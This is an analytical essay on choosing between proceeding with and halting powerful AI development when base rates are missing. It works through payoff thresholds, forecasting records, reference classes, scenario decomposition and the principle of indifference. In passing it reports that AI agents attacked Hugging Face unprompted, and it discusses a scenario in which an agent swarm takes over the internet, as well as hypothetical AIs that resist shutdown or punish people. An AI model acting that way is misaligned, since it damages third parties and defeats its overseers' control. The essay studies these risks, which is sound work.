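# Choosing Between Opposed AI Futures Without Base Rates

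## Two AI futures that call for opposite actions

Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on claims about events that have never happened. A company director or minister who must decide whether work on a very powerful system should continue has no past cases of people releasing or holding back such systems to learn from. People instead argue from imagined futures, describing what the system might do once it is running or what rivals might do if the work stopped. But for many of these stories, someone can tell another in which the opposite decision turns out to be right. Two claims about the future are *opposed hypotheses* when they cannot both be true and each, if true, would favour the action that the other disfavours. The same problem arises with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.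 Critics have long replied that some other god might reward the unbeliever.

In a simple case, one decision-maker can proceed with a powerful AI system or halt. In future A, proceeding leads to a disaster that halting would have prevented. In future B, a less careful developer takes the lead if the decision-maker halts.

Serious people worry about both futures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a concrete version of future A. Earlier that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of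 damage. Yet his own company also describes future B in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic warns there that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, but looks likely enough to prepare for.

A person can consistently fear both futures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman give the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control as the reason both to keep building and to set limits. The difficulty comes when the two fears support opposite choices in the same decision and someone has to say which should take priority.

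### The payoff table and its threshold

Suppose the four possible outcomes have these values:

| | Future A: proceeding leads to disaster | Future B: halting hands over the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +60 |
| Halt | +50 | −80 |

The numbers are fictitious. Nobody has measured anything in these units, and their only use is to make the arithmetic visible.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The probabilities that matter for a decision are the ones available when someone makes it, so the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, defines expected value by the agent's credences at that time. An action can therefore have a higher expected value than the alternative and still turn out worse.

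Let *p* be the decision-maker's credence in future A, and suppose for now that A and B are the only possibilities, so that the credence in B is 1 − *p*. Then:

- Proceeding has an expected value of −100*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which comes to 60 − 160*p*.
- Halting has an expected value of 50*p* − 80(1 − *p*), which comes to 130*p* − 80.

Halting beats proceeding when 130*p* − 80 is greater than 60 − 160*p*, that is, when 290*p* exceeds 140. So the decision-maker should halt if *p* is above about 0.48 and proceed if it is below.

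The threshold depends only on the differences within each column. Halting is better by 150 in future A and proceeding is better by 140 in future B, so the threshold is 140 / (150 + 140). If the disaster in A were worth −1,000 instead of −100, a credence in A of about 0.12 would be enough to justify halting. If the loss from halting in B were −400 instead of −80, halting would require a credence in A of about 0.75.

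Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a similar calculation with less arbitrary figures. He asks whether people now alive would have a longer life expectancy if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were launched at once or never. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be one third.

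With a limit of 97%, a person who puts the risk at 5% and a person who puts it at 80% agree on what to do, so their disagreement over the probability doesn't affect the decision. That result depends heavily on what Bostrom counts. His calculation leaves out future generations, and he says that his analysis does not on its own imply a policy. Someone who also cares about people not yet born could set the limit far lower. With the values in the table above, the 5% person and the 80% person would choose different actions, and the choice depends entirely on *p*.

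People usually estimate such a number from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. Futures A and B have no comparable past cases, so they have no base rate.

The decision-maker is left with a *prior*, the credence held before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the evidence itself. When the evidence is thin, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose that the system passes a safety test that it would pass half the time in future A and always in future B. A decision-maker who began with a credence of 0.6 in A should now have 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, and should proceed. One who began at 0.8 should now have 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, and should halt. Both updated correctly on the same result. More tests would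 eventually bring their credences together if the tests were good, but a deadline may not leave time for them.

The table is also crude because it treats "proceed" as a single action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers build it and how societies govern it. He is partly right, since *p* should be lower for a careful version of "proceed" than for a reckless one. But a careful developer still has to ask whether *p* has fallen far enough, which requires an estimate of *p* for careful development that the objection does not provide.

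There are also more than two options. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company that ends if the others do not follow. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", meaning that societies should acquire the ability to hold AI back in case stronger evidence shows that they must. Either option would add a row to the table, but choosing would still require credences, since the value of a conditional pause depends on how likely rivals are to join it.

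### What opposed hypotheses are about

Opposed hypotheses about AI concern quite different subjects, and it matters which, because the subject determines what evidence anyone could gather.

Some opposed futures concern how a future agent would treat us. A very powerful AI might reward the people who helped create it and punish those who stood in the way, or it might punish the people who hurried and reward those who held back. Taking the first possibility seriously would give a person a reason to help build AI, while taking the second seriously would give them a reason to refuse. Since no such agent exists to examine, the evidence consists almost entirely of reasoning about what it would have to gain.

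Others are about the motives an AI would have. For example, people who agree about what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face still disagree about why. The forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports a view that such behaviour is "more akin to addiction" than to deep misalignment (a settled difference between the system's aims and its developers'). If the cause is something like addiction, better training might remove a narrow craving, so a developer has some reason to carry on and fix it. If the system's aims are wrong, a more capable successor could be much more dangerous, which is a reason to halt. Experiments on existing systems can help distinguish these explanations, although findings about one model may not hold for the next.

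The remaining group is about how the world would respond to our policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei holds that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two views differ on whether a pause would open the way to a deal or give away the lead.

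Facts do bear on this dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which amounts to a lead of several years, while its research lead is only a few months. Slowing research would then risk less than people fear. If Parrack is right, future B becomes less likely, or less bad, for the United States as a whole. But a single American company might not be able to stop as safely, since its nearest rivals may be other American companies. Anthropic has made a commitment that applies when future B is more or less ruled out. It promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

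### Known chances, uncertain chances and outcomes nobody has thought of

"We don't know" can describe very different degrees of uncertainty. With a fair coin, we know the chance of heads but not the result. Car insurers know their probabilities almost as well. According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past data they use, which is accurate enough to run a business. Probabilities of geopolitical events are harder to estimate because people disagree about which past cases are comparable (the *reference class*), and the probability of human extinction from AI is, according to the essay, much harder still.

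At that end of the spectrum, the chances are uncertain. The essay describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters, and few people changed their minds. A decision-maker using the payoff table with this kind of uncertainty might be able to say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If *p* is 0.3, the expected value is 12 for proceeding and −41 for halting. If *p* is 0.7, it is −52 for proceeding and 11 for halting. Proceeding is therefore better at one end of the range and halting at the other, and the decision-maker has no good reason to pick any particular point in between.

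Outcomes that nobody has thought of are a worse problem, because they have no place in the table. The credences in A and B can be *p* and 1 − *p* only if A and B cover everything that could happen, and they do not. Proceeding might be safe and halting harmless. A rival might take the lead after a halt and then cause the disaster that the halt aimed to prevent. Bostrom lists further ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause later when it would help, or it might exempt national security and so push AI work from civilian laboratories into military ones. Someone who drew up the table before reading his list might have left these out, but could add columns for them afterwards. Philosophers use the term *unawareness* for having conceived of some outcomes only coarsely or not at all, and nobody can assign a value or a credence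 to those outcomes.

### Why unpredictable does not mean equally likely

The fact that nobody can predict whether A or B will come about does not justify giving each a credence of 0.5. Nobody can predict whether the next roll of a die will be a six, yet the chance is one in six. Calling two outcomes equally likely is a definite claim about their probabilities, and it needs a reason beyond our inability to be confident about which will happen.

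Treating ignorance as even odds also affects the decision. At *p* = 0.5, the table gives proceeding an expected value of −20 and halting −15, so a person who assumed even odds would conclude that work on the system must stop. If the value of proceeding in future B were 80 instead of 60, a change well within the range of anyone's guesswork, the expected value of proceeding would rise to −10, and the same person would conclude that work should go ahead.

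Equal credences are sometimes right. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, and not even whether it is fair, Greaves thinks you should give heads a credence of one half, because any other figure would be arbitrary. She extends this to certain stories about the far future. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but leaving her at the kerb might do the same through an equally plausible chain. The two possibilities therefore cancel out. This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that claims should get equal credence when there is no more reason to believe one than another.

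Real disputes are seldom that symmetrical. Greaves's example is whether saving children's lives, by increasing population, does more harm than good in the long run. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few, but they don't mirror each other, and she finds no plausible principle that would require equal credence in a claim and its denial merely because the arguments are inconclusive. Futures A and B are much more like the population case than the case of the old lady. The evidence for A comes largely from the behaviour of AI systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the evidence for B from the behaviour of companies and governments in competition. A decision-maker may be unable to weigh the two bodies of evidence against each other. That inability doesn't justify setting *p* at 0.5 any more than at 0.4 or 0.6,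 and with a threshold of 0.48, those last two values would lead to opposite actions.

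## Estimating probabilities for events that have never happened

A decision-maker who cannot simply set *p* at one half needs another way to estimate it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a good one exists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the extreme case of human extinction caused by AI and argue that governments should not act on people's estimates of its probability.

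### Three ways to justify a probability

Their argument starts from the premise that when a state limits what people may do, it owes them reasons, and that those reasons should not rest on controversial beliefs a reasonable person could reject. A minister who restricts people because of a forecast therefore has to justify the forecast, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would seriously disadvantage some companies and users, who could fairly ask how the government arrived at the probability behind it.

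Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory that implies the probability, or personal judgement backed by a good record. They think all three fail here.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about these two questions.

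Theory can sometimes provide a probability without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. Estimates of asteroid risk come close to this in real life. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation of how much computing power a human-level system would need, assuming it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even a correct answer would not show whether people could control the system.

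Without base rates, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written reasons contained hardly any quantitative models and a lot of speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

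We might still judge whom to believe by forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that scoring fails to reveal errors about rare events anyway. Suppose forecasters F and G each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. G is badly wrong about the kind of event that matters here, but the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those the difference in expected score is tiny.

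If G's floor is ε, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores is of order ε² under the logarithmic score (which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and ε³ under the Brier score (which uses the squared error). Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the noise in an average over *N* forecasts is about √(0.1/*N*). Detecting the gap therefore takes of order 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts for the first and a trillion for the second, too many for anyone to detect G's error in practice. The opposite error is easy to detect, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. A forecaster with a wide range in mind therefore has a reason to report the upper end.

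The point about scoring seems right, and it is the hardest part of the argument to answer. The premise about government covers only what a state may impose on people who disagree, and the two writers accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their standard also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk, because that is a forecast about a policy nobody has tried. They hold that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That may settle who has to give reasons in public, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between proceeding and halting and wants to know how likely future A is.

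### What a number is good for

Forecasters reply that nobody can avoid estimating. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but it is hard to compare with other forecasts or to score afterwards. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators confidently disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could see from those figures how likely forecasters thought an invasion was and when they raised their estimates.

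Stating probabilities as numbers also lets people correct their views before the final event. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They also estimate the chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a national power grid in the next five years, the first at 1% and the second at 80%. If the attack happens, the evidence favours the second person's view of AI by 80 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the first person's view by about 5 to 1 (0.99 against 0.20). This evidence bears on extinction only to the extent that each person's two estimates come from the same view of AI, but it is more useful than arguing over the word "negligible".

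The reply assumes that people have a fairly stable belief for the number to express, but some don't. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, discusses a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, they gave a median answer of 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

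A 750,000-fold change caused by a question's wording is alarming, but the respondents were members of the public, and practised forecasters may be steadier. Even officials can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

### Choosing a reference class

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the case at hand. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for base rates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He collected several sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble, and worked out how often the events in each set had ended badly.

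He gives most weight to the arrival of a much more capable species, and asks what share of other species it drives to extinction within fifty years. His estimates run from 0 to 67%. The highest is the share of large-animal genera that vanished soon after humans arrived. The lowest is the measured effect of introduced plant-eating mammals on island birds, but each introduced predator species raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

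Much of the spread comes from the choice of reference class. About half of all large-animal species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the estimate is 50%. If the class is great apes, only one of the eight species caused such extinctions, so dividing by eight gives 6.25%. If the class is primates, with some 450 species, the estimate is 0.11%. All three calculations use the same history and arithmetic, but they differ in what the estimator thinks an AGI resembles.

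The method of averaging matters nearly as much. The weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates is 6.69%, about 13 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. The geometric mean is lower because one very small estimate can reduce it greatly. For example, the arithmetic mean of two of the figures above, 50% and 0.11%, is about 25%. In odds, they are 1 to 1 and roughly 1 to 900, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 30, or about 3%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest value. His more detailed tables give 8.24% and 0.907% for the same quantity, about a ninefold gap.

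He also estimates the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant species takes over. The means are 5.99% and 0.0141%, which differ by a factor of about 425. Because these are shares of resources, 5.99% is not the probability of an AI takeover. The inputs include the half of the world's land that people use, the 0.016% of global biomass made up of humans and their domesticated species, and both figures divided among the apes and the primates.

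If a decision-maker thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, the correct average under the rules of probability is the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each class is to be right. A geometric mean makes more sense for several rough measurements of one quantity whose errors multiply. The list mixes the two cases, since "humans" and "primates" are rival classes while two counts of land use measure nearly the same thing. For an expected-value calculation, the arithmetic mean is generally the better choice, but it depends almost entirely on whether the few largest estimates belong on the list.

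The estimates for a fifty-year period also depend on how time is measured. Humans took thousands of years to do their damage, so if an AGI moved at the pace of a species, the human-based figures would shrink to almost zero over fifty years. If time should instead be measured by the amount of computation performed, the figures would keep their full size. Freitas-Groff gives the two measures equal weight.

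Other classes give quite different estimates. For known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, the arithmetic mean is about 0.005% over fifty years, some 1,200 times lower than for new species. For dangerous inventions it is 3.94%, but no invention has ever caused human extinction, so that figure depends on a prior. With his prior, the estimate after *n* harmless inventions is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.5% after a hundred. Counting "weapons" as one invention therefore gives a higher risk than counting every weapon separately.

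His overall range for human extinction from AGI by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A range this wide can still settle some decisions, though Narayanan and Kapoor could take it as proof of their point. If the disaster in future A meant extinction, the whole range would lie below the payoff table's original threshold of 0.48. But the range includes the threshold of 0.12, for a disaster worth −1,000, so the exercise could not settle the choice in that case. It does show which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high estimate, which gives two people who disagree something specific to argue about.

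### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within a few years, so they have a track record. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

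Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. On a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year before that. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

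Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and the misses are not independent, since many come from the same mistake of doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output and employment so far. They also did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. The large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

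The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test of whether such accuracy carries over to forecasts of catastrophe, because the same people answered both kinds of question. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 169 participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

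The results don't support trusting the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the experts had been more accurate on AI. Across the participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test covers only about three years, and the next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

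Evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarce. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined judgements from 1988 and 1997 about events five, ten and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help at long range on some subjects, but the specialists in nuclear proliferation had decades of earlier cases to study.

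Success in predicting AI capabilities is evidence about how soon a dangerous system could exist, which a decision-maker needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about that system's motives. A benchmark has a scale, a trend and a date when everyone can see the score, but nobody has an equivalent for the motives of an AI that does not yet exist. Someone could have predicted the 94% on FrontierMath exactly and still have no idea whether the system that achieved it would resist being shut down. Faster progress also doesn't clearly favour either column of the payoff table, because it makes a misbehaving system more dangerous, as in future A, and increases what a rival could gain during a halt, as in future B.

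People revise their broader views when AI surprises them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In a later survey of the same panel, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, though nobody can score that forecast yet.

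AI systems may soon take over some of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions, which ask what would happen *if* something else did. The payoff table needs answers to conditional questions about what would follow from proceeding and from halting.

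### Breaking a scenario into steps

An event that has never happened can still have parts that people know something about. A known mechanism may limit how likely it is, some of the steps leading to it may have happened before, and there may be early signs of it.

Even a long record of past events is an unreliable guide to much larger ones without a known mechanism that would make the pattern continue. titotal takes a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical curve, and extends the curve to the death of the whole human population. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension adds another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would lower the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. Asteroid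 estimates also go beyond the observed cases, but physics gives some reason to expect the pattern to hold. However, physics can't be used to predict whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year is specific enough to divide into steps. Sufficiently capable agents must exist by then. Someone must give them access to the open internet, or they must gain it themselves. They must then misbehave as badly as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and defenders must fail to stop them before the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities of these steps are 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.06 for the whole scenario.

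The scenario is partly knowable, and the exercise shows where evidence would help. The track record of capability forecasts bears on the first step. The third step now has a precedent, although we cannot tell from one attack how often a more capable swarm would behave the same way. The fourth depends on computer security, which has its own experts and a long history of attacks.

But the figure of 0.06 is sensitive to its inputs. Lowering the four probabilities to 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.005, and raising them to 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.22, about 45 times as much. None of these changes is outlandish. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right, whatever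 the answer turned out to be.

A worse error is to treat the steps as independent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since whatever helps a candidate survive one tends to help him survive the next. If Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance, his initial chance of passing any given stage would still be 50%. But his chance of passing all six would be half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%, which is 17 times the figure for independent stages.

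The steps in the swarm scenario probably have common causes too. Developers in a hurry might give agents too much access, miss the warning signs and respond slowly when something went wrong. Anyone who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened is likely to underestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

The product also covers only one route to the outcome. Criminals might direct a swarm to do the same damage, for example, and the total probability has to include that. Adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each come to about 35%, and a sceptic can usually find more steps to add. Before multiplying, it helps to check that each step is necessary and that no other route leads to the same result.

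### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because the vaguer version comes true whenever the detailed one does. Yet people often judge a scenario to be more likely when it is told as a detailed story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were typically more than three times as high.

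The invasion supplied a cause for the break in relations, which made the break seem easier to believe. Stories about AI often have the same effect. An account of a swarm that escapes, hides on hijacked machines and cripples the banks may feel more plausible than the bare statement that AI agents will do enormous damage, though it cannot be more probable. The same is true of a detailed story in which one company halts, a named rival takes the lead and disaster follows. A decision-maker who compares a detailed story about one future with a single sentence about another may give the first too high a credence simply because it was described more fully. A partial remedy is to estimate the probability of the plain outcome before hearing the story, and then to give no detailed version a higher probability than that.

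## When equal ignorance justifies equal probabilities

When base rates, theory and good track records are all missing, a decision-maker can still try to use the principle of indifference, which assigns claims equal credence when nothing favours one over another. If the principle applies to two opposed AI futures with equal stakes, the decision-maker can set both aside without estimating how likely either one is.

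### The rule and its conditions

Greaves states the rule for a set of claims of which no two can be true together. Call them Q₁ to Qₙ, and let Q be the claim that one of them is true. If the claims are evidentially symmetric for a person, then any credences that the person can rationally hold satisfy

C(Qᵢ | Q) = C(Qⱼ | Q) for every *i* and *j*,

where C(Qᵢ | Q) is the credence in Qᵢ on the assumption that Q is true. *Evidential symmetry* means having no more reason to believe one claim than another. A person may have no evidence about which claim is true, or may have evidence that favours each of them in exactly the same way, as when two equally reliable friends give opposite reports of a coin toss.

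The rule only compares the claims with one another. It doesn't determine how likely any of them is, so two equally likely stories about future AIs could each have a probability of 0.4 or of one in a billion.

The rule requires your evidence to be symmetric, even if the coin isn't. Suppose you learn that the coin of unknown fairness is bent, but not which way. Its real chance of heads is almost certainly not one half. But you still have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so your credence in heads should stay at one half.

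### How the division of possibilities changes the answer

Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that every book there has a cover of a single colour. The book will be either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one half that it will be red. But Greaves points out that it will also be red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which suggests one fifth.

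A *partition* is a division of the possibilities into alternatives of which exactly one is true. The book's possible colours can be partitioned in several ways, and the rule gives a different credence for each. The trouble here comes from splitting "not red" into four parts while leaving "red" whole. Treating the list of colours as the natural partition would require deciding whether turquoise is a separate colour, and Greaves sees nothing especially natural about either decision. She suggests that the rule may not apply to the book.

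The same problem arises with quantities, even when each way of measuring them seems natural. Suppose a rival developer will need between one and three years to catch up, and we know nothing more. If we spread our credence evenly over the time, the chance that the rival catches up within 18 months is 25%. If we spread it evenly over the rival's speed, which is between a third of the gap and the whole gap per year, the chance is 50%.

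The same thing happens with future AIs that might penalise people for what they do now. Suppose a powerful AI will penalise those who did not help build it, those who did, or neither group, and we have no evidence about which. The table shows the credences that result from three ways of dividing these possibilities.

| | Penalises non-helpers | Penalises helpers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
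| Ask first whether it penalises non-helpers, then split the rest | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ask first whether it penalises helpers, then split the rest | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If each penalty is 120 units, the three-way split makes the expected penalty 40 whether a person helps or refuses, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Asking about non-helpers first makes the expected penalty 60 for refusing and 30 for helping, which favors helping. Asking about helpers first reverses those figures and favors refusing. Every row treats the alternatives equally at each step, so a person could reach any of the three conclusions by choosing which question to ask first. Counting arguments, which infer that an outcome is likely because many of the possibilities produce it, have the same problem, because the count depends on how someone has divided the possibilities.

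Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false and that probabilities must come from observed frequencies or knowledge of mechanisms. Roger White, whose work Greaves discusses, instead blames people for calling claims symmetric too quickly. The table partly supports him. If "penalises non-helpers" is as likely as its denial and as likely as "penalises helpers", then each of the two penalising AIs gets a probability of one half, which leaves nothing for "neither". At least one of those symmetries must be wrong. The comparison with the denial is more doubtful, because the denial covers every AI that penalises helpers and every AI that has no interest in the matter. But someone who rejects that comparison still needs a reason to think that the two penalising AIs are equally likely.

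### Lenman and Greaves on remote effects

Philosophers of probability had disputed the principle for decades before it became important to an argument in ethics. In a paper published in 2000, James Lenman attacked consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. His argument starts from the claim that small actions easily affect who will exist. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her and other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

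The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the whole. If the whole determines whether an action is right, we can hardly ever know whether we are acting rightly. *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an MIT ethics course, applies this argument to the Holocaust. If consequentialism were true, it would be nearly impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since we plainly do know, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

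Greaves rejects the earlier consequentialist view that an action's effects fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation. G. E. Moore had suggested that the effects become trifling after a while, and J. J. C. Smart had compared them to ripples on a pond.

She also rejects the idea that the remote effects, although large, will cancel out. Some cancelling is almost certain, but it usually leaves a large net effect. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent remote effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1. Their sum is 0 on average, but its typical size is the square root of its variance. Each effect has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent effects add up, so the sum has a variance of 10,000 and is typically about 100 in one direction or the other. The chance that it is exactly 0 is less than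 1%. More effects make the typical sum larger, though smaller as a share of the number of effects. With a million effects, it would be about 1,000.

Suppose that helping the old lady is also certain to do 1 unit of good. Once we count all 10,000 remote effects, the chance that helping turns out better than walking on is only about 50.4%. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually have better consequences than another.

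Comparing expected values gives a different answer. Each remote effect adds 0.5 × 1 and subtracts 0.5 × 1, so all 10,000 together add nothing. The expected advantage of helping is exactly 1, the good we could foresee. Since Greaves judges decisions by expected value, she concludes that unforeseeable effects of this kind give no reason to decide differently.

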